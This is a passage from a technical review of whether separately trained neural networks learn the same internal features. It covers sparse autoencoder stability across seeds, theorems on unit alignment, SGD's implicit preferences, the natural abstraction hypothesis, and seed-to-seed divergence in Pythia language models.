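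The share of unstable directions also depends on the SAE's design. Raising k from 32 to 80 increased it from 5% to 12%. An SAE with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK had almost no unstable directions but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training helped only up to a point, with about 8% still unstable after 10 billion tokens. It worked better to collect directions from several SAEs, keep those most likely to reappear, and train briefly from there. The resulting dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and reconstructed the activations about as well.

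### Predicting stability from a single dictionary

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from one SAE which of its directions would reappear in others. They trained three SAEs with different seeds on a layer of Pythia-70M and calculated six statistics for each direction, including how often and how strongly it was active. They measured success by the chance that the predictor would rank a random stable direction above a random unstable one. Guessing would score 0.5.

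All six statistics together scored 0.869, and frequency of activation alone scored 0.610. Crowding was the best single predictor, at 0.816. It is the average cosine between a direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded directions were more likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer an SAE more alternatives.

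Matched directions were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost no correlation. This is evidence against the possibility that crowded directions only appear to recur because another dictionary is likely to have some direction close to them. Unstable directions could still share a subspace, since several hundred dimensions leave room for many directions that are far apart.

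A predictor fitted to Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-410M as one fitted to Pythia-410M itself, and somewhat less well on GPT-2. The scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Lim and colleagues left out directions that reappeared in only one of the other two dictionaries. All the SAEs were also trained on the same text in the same order, so the results don't show whether the directions would reappear if the order changed.

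### The seed of the model and the seed of the autoencoder

The SAEs compared in these seed experiments described the same activations from the same language model. Their disagreement therefore comes from the method and doesn't show whether two separately trained language models would have different feature directions. Lim and colleagues' predictor applies to several models, but it predicts whether a direction will reappear in another SAE for the same model.

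Comparing directions across separately trained models is harder. Two models can have the same geometry in differently rotated spaces, so the cosine between their directions is meaningless until a researcher has aligned the spaces. Researchers can instead match directions by their activity on the same inputs, as with units. With either method, SAEs trained on the same model also disagree, which limits what the comparison can show. If two SAEs share 42% of their directions when trained on the same model but only 10% when trained on models with different seeds, the model's seed has made a large difference. A drop to 40% would mean it had made little difference. A fair test would therefore involve training several SAEs on each of several runs and comparing agreement within runs with agreement between them.

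### Autoencoders fitted to random networks

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the resulting directions could still score highly when the researchers used them to predict where the directions would be active. A direction in an untrained network, like an untrained unit, can track a feature by accident. An accurate description therefore shows that a direction tracks a feature, but not that the network learned to track it.

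Stability across SAE seeds did distinguish the two networks. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, many directions from the trained GPT-2 were stable, but very few from the random one were. So a researcher who finds a convincing description of a direction should check whether the direction reappears with another seed, and whether an SAE fitted to a random network produces equally convincing descriptions. Even a stable direction may have no effect on the model's behaviour, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

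## Arguments for and against convergence between runs

Measurements show how much two runs agree, but not why they agree or whether larger models will agree more. Some researchers expect convergence because hard tasks have only a few good solutions, others because the optimiser tends to reach the same solution out of many, and others because the same features exist in the world for any network to learn. However, some networks produce the same outputs through very different internal computations. The arguments also concern different kinds of agreement. For example, a proof that two runs share the same geometry may imply nothing about their individual units.

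### Why hard tasks might force units to match

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, the principle that the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, and the more alike those networks must be. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this idea into theorems, comparing networks by the weighted sums that units receive before the nonlinearity.

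Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one network's weighted sums into the other's for every input. The map must be one-to-one, so it can't discard information. The networks are strongly aligned if each unit's weighted sum in one network is a multiple of a single unit's weighted sum in the other. A rotated copy of a layer is weakly aligned with the original, but usually not strongly aligned.

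A network uses a ReLU unit if the unit's weighted sum is above zero for some inputs and below zero for others, and the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight. A unit whose weighted sum never crosses zero is either always off or linear, so it adds no nonlinearity.

The main theorem states that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used unit in the earlier layer has a strongly aligned counterpart. The proof relies on the kink in the ReLU, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose network A has two units with weighted sums p and q, and network B has the same layer rotated by 45 degrees, so that its units receive (p − q)/√2 and (p + q)/√2. If p stays at 1 while q rises from 0.5 to 1.5, both of A's units stay on, so the values in A's next layer move along a straight line. One of B's units switches off when q reaches 1, so the path in B's next layer bends there.

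An affine map sends straight lines to straight lines, so it can't turn A's straight path into B's bent one. At p = 0, A's path bends and B's doesn't. The map could remove that bend only by discarding the direction in which it occurs, which the definition forbids. The two networks are therefore not weakly aligned at the next layer. Weak alignment there would require their kinks to occur at the same inputs, which happens only if the units' axes match.

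The theorem also gives a minimum share of matched axes:

share matched ≥ m/d,

where d is the width of the layer and m is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that architecture could do the task equally well. If a layer has 500 units and no network could manage with fewer than 400 used ones, at least 80% of the axes match. A hard task in this theory is one with a large m.

Strongly aligned units may still respond to opposite inputs, because the multiple can be negative. Suppose t lies between −1 and 1, and A has the unit max(0, t). B can supply its next layer with the same value as

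max(0, −t) + max(0, t + 1) − 1.

B's second unit is on for every t above −1, so it supplies only a linear term. The theorem pairs A's unit with max(0, −t), which is on exactly when A's unit is off. If all values of t are equally likely, the correlation between the two units' activations is −0.6. Two such units share a boundary, but they don't track the same feature in the sense used here.

Real layers are also never exactly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi prove an approximate version in which the guaranteed share falls with the square of the alignment errors. This version contains a constant that they haven't calculated for any architecture, so nobody knows how small the errors have to be.

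### From the output back to the first layer

The theorem about kinks assumes weak alignment at two layers, and another theorem derives that alignment from the networks' matching outputs. Suppose two networks compute the same function. Each network's output is a weighted sum of the units in the layer below. If only one set of units could produce that sum, both networks must contain those units, so they are strongly aligned at that layer. The same reasoning applies to the next layer down, and so on towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering.

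Separate runs don't compute exactly the same function, however. In the approximate version, each layer going back from the output can multiply the mismatch by some factor. If the factor is 2, ten layers can multiply the mismatch by up to 1,024 and the squared error in the bound by about a million. The outputs would then have to agree extremely closely for the bound to guarantee anything about the lower layers.

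The premise that only one set of units could produce the sum has exceptions too. Nonlinear units can combine into something linear, as in max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, and a network could contain several layers that together do nothing. Yamins and Nayebi assume minimal layers, with no redundant units, and prove that the remaining exceptions need such special weights that a random draw would have zero probability of producing them. But training doesn't draw weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason for training to favour the exceptions, though they leave the question open.

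Yamins and Nayebi also discuss an experiment by Imran Thobani and colleagues, who trained networks similar to AlexNet from different seeds. A linear map between the networks fit quite well before each nonlinearity and much less well after it, but the fit improved again once the next layer's weights were applied. Yamins and Nayebi take the drop in fit as a sign that the nonlinearities are in use. But two networks with the same units in a different order would also use their nonlinearities and would show no drop. The drop is therefore evidence that these networks share only some of their axes, unless many matched units point in opposite directions.

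### Whether trained networks are minimal

Yamins and Nayebi guess that m/d is moderate or high in real networks. They argue that a few thousand units per layer isn't many for recognising a thousand kinds of object or predicting any text, and that larger language models keep improving, so the additional units must be doing something useful. This suggests that trained networks use most of their units. But m is the smallest number of units that any network could manage with, and a unit can be useful in one network without being necessary in all of them. Pinson, for example, merged many of a small classifier's units with almost no rise in the loss.

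The share of matched units is a rough test of the guess. In the Pythia models compared across seeds, the share of units that were mutual nearest neighbours fell from about 17% in the smallest model to about 5% in the largest. If the larger models met the theorem's conditions and mutual nearest neighbours were a fair count of matched axes, m/d would be at most about 5%. The count includes loose matches and misses units that point in opposite directions, but it would have to miss most of the matches for m/d to be high.

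More likely, at least one of the theorem's conditions fails. The near duplicates in GPT-2 show that such networks aren't strictly minimal. Weak alignment may fail as well. If two runs mix their features differently, their kinks lie in different places, and the theorem then implies that their adjacent layers can't both be weakly aligned. A low share of matched units is consistent with the theorem but suggests that it covers only a small part of what large models learn.

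The number of matched units still rises with model size, which would make sense if m grew more slowly than width. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Harder tasks made the networks' learned dynamics more similar across seeds but their weights more different. This result supports the principle, though not the claim about units.

In transformers, the theorems apply to the attention heads and the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, but not to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. This is consistent with the results of Kapoor and colleagues, who did not find shared axes in vision transformers. It doesn't explain the low share in GPT-2, because the researchers compared feed-forward units there, which the theorems do cover.

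### A preference built into the optimiser

Two runs could also agree because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) tends toward some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the desired output is the input plus random noise. The best function is the identity, so every pair with ab = 1 is equally good, including (1, 1) and (4, 0.25). In the experiments, SGD quickly reached this set of solutions, then drifted slowly along it until it settled near (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

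A short calculation shows why. Each update adds δb to a and δa to b, where δ is proportional to the learning rate, the error and the input. Therefore

new (a² − b²) = (1 − δ²) × old (a² − b²).

Every noisy step brings the two sizes slightly closer together. With infinitely small steps, δ² would be negligible and the difference would never change, so the final weights would depend on the starting ones. The drift also depends on errors persisting, and here noise in the labels keeps them from disappearing.

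Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, generalise this to deep linear networks. They approximate SGD as minimising the loss plus a term proportional to the learning rate times the average squared size of the gradient. In the example with two numbers, this term is proportional to a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) but about 16 at (4, 0.25). Their network is a stack of trainable linear layers between two fixed matrices, which stand for the rest of a larger network.

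They prove that any two such networks at a minimum of this combined objective have the same hidden geometry, up to a rotation and a change of scale. The networks may differ in depth, width and starting weights, and may receive differently transformed inputs. Most solutions that minimise the loss alone lack this property, because multiplying a layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves the output unchanged but can distort the hidden geometry.

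The result concerns only geometry and allows any rotation of a hidden layer, so it gives no reason to expect matching units. It also holds for every pair of layers, including an early layer in one network and a late one in the other, because the middle layers do little more than rotate their input, whereas a real image classifier computes different features at different depths. The proof also requires errors that are independent of the input. A real classifier makes more mistakes on some images than on others, and Ziyin and Chuang acknowledge that such a classifier's solution would not have this universal geometry.

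Of the six listed ways to break the agreement, weight decay is the most relevant because so many networks use it. Suppose two networks must output the numbers x₁ and x₂, but one receives the second number multiplied by 9. If weight decay replaces the gradient term, that network splits the necessary division by 9 equally between two layers. Each layer divides by 3, so the hidden layer contains x₁ and 3x₂. The network that receives the original numbers has x₁ and x₂ in its hidden layer, so the geometries differ. This difference comes from the inputs, and two runs on the same data with different seeds would both end with x₁ and 3x₂, up to a rotation. Transforming the labels, or giving each network information the other lacks, also matters only when the training data differ.

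The other three obstacles are more likely to keep runs that differ only in their seeds from converging. Training with infinitely small steps preserves the influence of the starting weights. A run can get stuck at a saddle point, where it has learned only the strongest patterns. And the preferred solution may lie where the loss is too steep for training with a finite learning rate to settle, a limit that researchers call the edge of stability.

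### Learning the identity without identity layers

Arditi and colleagues tested the same theory on larger networks with residual connections, in which each layer adds a learned linear change to its input. They trained two-layer networks to output their input, again with noise added to the labels. The weights did not shrink to zero, even though a network with all its weights at zero already outputs its input unchanged.

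In 16 runs with 16-dimensional inputs and equal noise in every direction, each layer came close to a rotation or reflection, and the second layer undid the first. The theory predicts this, because such layers minimise the gradient term, but it doesn't determine which rotation a run will learn. The hidden units therefore computed different things in different runs, even though the layers had similar geometry.

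When the noise was stronger in some directions, the first layer stretched each direction in proportion to the fourth root of its noise variance, so a direction with sixteen times the variance was stretched twice as much. If the first layer stretches a direction by a factor of a and the second scales it by 1/a, the gradient term is proportional to a² + λ/a², where λ is the noise variance. This term is smallest when a⁴ = λ, which gives the fourth root. The noise therefore determines the shape of the hidden layer without changing the best function.

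Weight decay pulled the layers towards the identity, and with equal noise they came close to it. With unequal noise they ended between the identity and the fourth-root solution, as the theory predicts.

Arditi and colleagues then wrote each weight matrix as a product of two trainable matrices. The network could still compute the same functions, but now the weights shrank to zero, even without weight decay. The gradient for each factor contains the other factor, so both gradients vanish when both factors are zero, and no other solution has so small a gradient term. The weights also shrank to zero with a ReLU between the two factors. Randomly drawn weights would have zero probability of being exactly zero, but training moves the weights toward that point, so an argument from random draws can't rule out exceptions to zippering in trained networks.

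These experiments use small networks and a fresh example at every step, and the theory identifies the preferred solutions but does not prove that SGD reaches them. Some predictions also failed when the inputs and the noise varied most in different directions. Within these limits, the experiments are good evidence that an optimiser can make runs agree on something the task does not determine. They also show that what the runs agree on can depend on the label noise or on how the weights are parameterised.

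### Features that belong to the world

According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, agreement between runs comes from the world rather than from the network. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away. The second is that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries.

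A gas, the standard example, contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough for most predictions about its effects elsewhere. Wentworth later made the idea more precise by asking for a variable that explains why the parts of a system are related and can be recovered from any sufficiently large part. The bias of a coin is such a variable for a thousand flips. Once the bias is known, no flip gives information about another, and any few hundred flips are enough to estimate the bias.

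Each claim has met objections, several of them in the discussion of Wentworth's post. One commenter doubts that the useful summary has a definite size. After temperature and pressure, measuring the air currents in the box would improve predictions a little more, and so would further measurements, with no obvious place to stop. The commenter also points out that languages, cultures and academic fields divide the world differently, and distinguishes the weak claim that useful summaries exist from the strong claim that each phenomenon has only one natural summary.

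Wentworth replies that not everyone needs to use the same abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, so two people who both have a concept of snow can't have slightly different ones. This would explain how someone can learn what a word means from a handful of examples.

The most relevant objection to the claim about different learners is that a learner's capacity may be limited. When a learner can't store the whole summary, as when a network has fewer units than there are useful features, what it should keep depends on its goals. Two networks with different training objectives could therefore keep different features of the same world, even if the hypothesis is right about what a complete summary would contain.

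*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post, proposes the weaker claim that learners acquire similar abstractions when they have similar data, goals and constraints, and that a change in architecture or training may lead to different ones. The claim is modelled on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both had to move fast through water. But that shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, became fast predators with a very different body.

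Ordinary image classifiers and people agree about photographs of apples, but a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label an apple a toaster. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions. These networks could be fooled only by changes that made sense to people. For example, turning a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and made the white of the cloud into snow. This suggests that agreement on ordinary photographs can hide differences that appear only when images are altered to fool the classifier, and that the right constraint can remove some of those differences.

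A defender of natural abstractions replies in the comments that the important pressures are nearly universal, because every learner has to predict well with limited time and memory. The defender concedes that the hypothesis would be weaker and less interesting if learners had to share more than that to agree.

Comparing runs that differ only in their seeds can't decide between the two hypotheses, because the runs share their architecture, data and objective, so both hypotheses predict agreement. Neither predicts that individual units will match, since a network could represent temperature with one unit or spread it over a thousand. Even Pythia and GPT-2 differ in few of the conditions that matter under the weaker hypothesis, because both are transformers trained to predict English text.

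### Two networks that draw the same skull

A vivid case against convergence comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, and plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel gives an image of everything that unit does.

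The original skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site displayed 15 images at a time, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and connections of the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. Nobody set the skull as a target. The networks started small and grew, and their units could use functions such as sines and bell curves. A bell curve applied to the horizontal coordinate is symmetrical about the middle, so one unit can make everything built on it symmetrical.

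Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used SGD to train the same layered architecture from new random weights to reproduce the colour of every pixel. The hidden units of the two networks look different even though the final pictures look identical.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct hidden patterns. The SGD network has many more, with irregular patches and fine ripples that look little like a skull, and left-right symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 hidden layers.

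The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth, and another made an eye appear to wink. Most of the changes kept the skull recognisable and symmetrical. In the SGD network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. The researchers published examples they considered representative and also released every sweep.

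They call the SGD network's representation fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if separate pieces of the network handle what could be a single concept, as when different weights draw the left and right sides of a symmetrical face. It is entangled if things that ought to vary independently affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background. They hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults, even in large models that perform very well.

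The SGD network might contain the same tidy features along directions that don't line up with its units. To test this, Kumar and colleagues plotted the layers' principal components and moved the weights in random directions. The SGD network remained disordered, while the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. The disorder also remained when they used only ReLU units. So the difference is probably not just a rotation of the same features, though principal components are only one of many possible sets of directions.

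### How far the skull generalises

The experiment shows that two networks can have the same output and very different hidden units. It is much weaker evidence about what SGD does in general, because the networks differ in more than their training method. The evolved network began small and added connections gradually, while SGD started with random values for every connection in the layered version, including those absent from the evolved network. Visitors also chose which networks survived over many generations, and probably favoured lineages whose mutations produced interesting variations. This would have selected for networks in which weight changes had meaningful effects, a pressure that was absent from the SGD training.

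A network trained on a single picture also gains little from learning symmetry. The training set contains every pixel, so the network never has to predict one side of the face from the other. In the family-tree network, by contrast, using the same units for English and Italian relatives reduced the error. A network that had to draw thousands of symmetrical faces with limited units would gain more from a shared mechanism.

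Kumar and colleagues also look for signs of fracture in language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. The researchers conclude that it used different mechanisms for the two sums. The repeated error can't establish that, because a single adding mechanism would also fail if it received a garbled number. The researchers add that later models may give the right answers and still be fractured inside. That is possible, so only internal evidence can settle the question.

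The comparison also gives little evidence about whether runs with different seeds converge, because it was between evolution and SGD, not between SGD runs. Several SGD runs on the skull could share the same ripples or have nothing in common. Nor does the comparison contradict the theorems about hard tasks, because the SGD network used many more patterns than the 24 that were sufficient and so was far from minimal.

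### Where language models from different seeds disagree

Zippering begins at the output, so it matters whether separate runs behave alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart. Agreement didn't rise steadily:

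| Training steps | Change in agreement | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | almost none | predictions stay nearly uniform |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | how to use the context |
| after 2,000 | recovers slowly in larger models | more reliable use of context |

The models' predictions improved on average throughout, even while they were growing less alike. Suppose two models at first give each of 1,000 words a probability of 0.001. Later, both have improved by raising the correct word to 0.1, but they disagree far more because one gives 0.6 to the wrong word "river" and the other gives 0.6 to the wrong word "road".

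Runs of larger models regained more agreement late in training, while runs of the smallest size ended about as far apart as they had started. Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they finished further apart than they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The main results come from only 4,662 tokens of English text and from models far smaller than today's largest.

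These results give mixed support to the argument from hard tasks. The argument depends on outputs becoming more alike, and those of larger models do. But no two runs reach the near-identical outputs from which zippering could start, and the smaller models' outputs barely converge on rare words. Agreement between outputs can also change separately from agreement between units. After 1,000 steps, when predictions were moving apart, the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had more matched units across seeds than at the end of training.

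### Experiments that could separate the arguments

Researchers could test the argument from hard tasks by widening a network while holding its task and final loss fixed. The task should still require about the same number of units, so the theorem would guarantee matches for a smaller share of the network's units. If the number of matches kept growing, as the limited-capacity model of Dravid and colleagues predicts, the additional matches would need another explanation. Comparisons of existing models can't separate the two explanations, because larger models also reach a lower loss.

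Changing the learning rate or batch size tests the optimiser's role, because the gradient term grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. If this term causes the agreement, runs with very low learning rates or very large batches should keep more of the geometry of their starting weights, even when they fit the data equally well. If the argument from hard tasks is right, there should be no such effect as long as the networks remain minimal and compute the same function. The cleanest test would use the same starting weights at every setting and measure units and geometry separately, since the optimiser argument concerns only geometry.

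To decide between natural and convergent abstractions, researchers would have to vary the architecture and the objective while keeping the subject matter the same. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks that use a given concept should still agree on its borderline cases. On the convergent account, they may agree on ordinary inputs but disagree on altered ones. Researchers could measure this by altering an image until one network's answer changes and checking whether other networks' answers change too, an approach suggested by Fort's multi-resolution classifiers.

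The skull experiment needs more pictures and more random seeds. One network could learn thousands of symmetrical faces, with an additional input that selects the face. If a hard task forces good structure, symmetrical units should appear as the number of faces grows, and the same units should recur in other runs. If Kumar and colleagues are right, the network should still compute the two sides of each face separately, even when every picture is correct, and changing single weights would show this.

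A test on language models would take less compute, since the runs already exist. Researchers could sort the units by the tokens that activate them, then compare how often units for common function words and units for rare nouns have matches in other runs. If agreement spreads down from the output, the units for function words should match more often, because the outputs agree on those words. Researchers would have to compare units that are active equally often, since rare activations also make a correlation harder to estimate.
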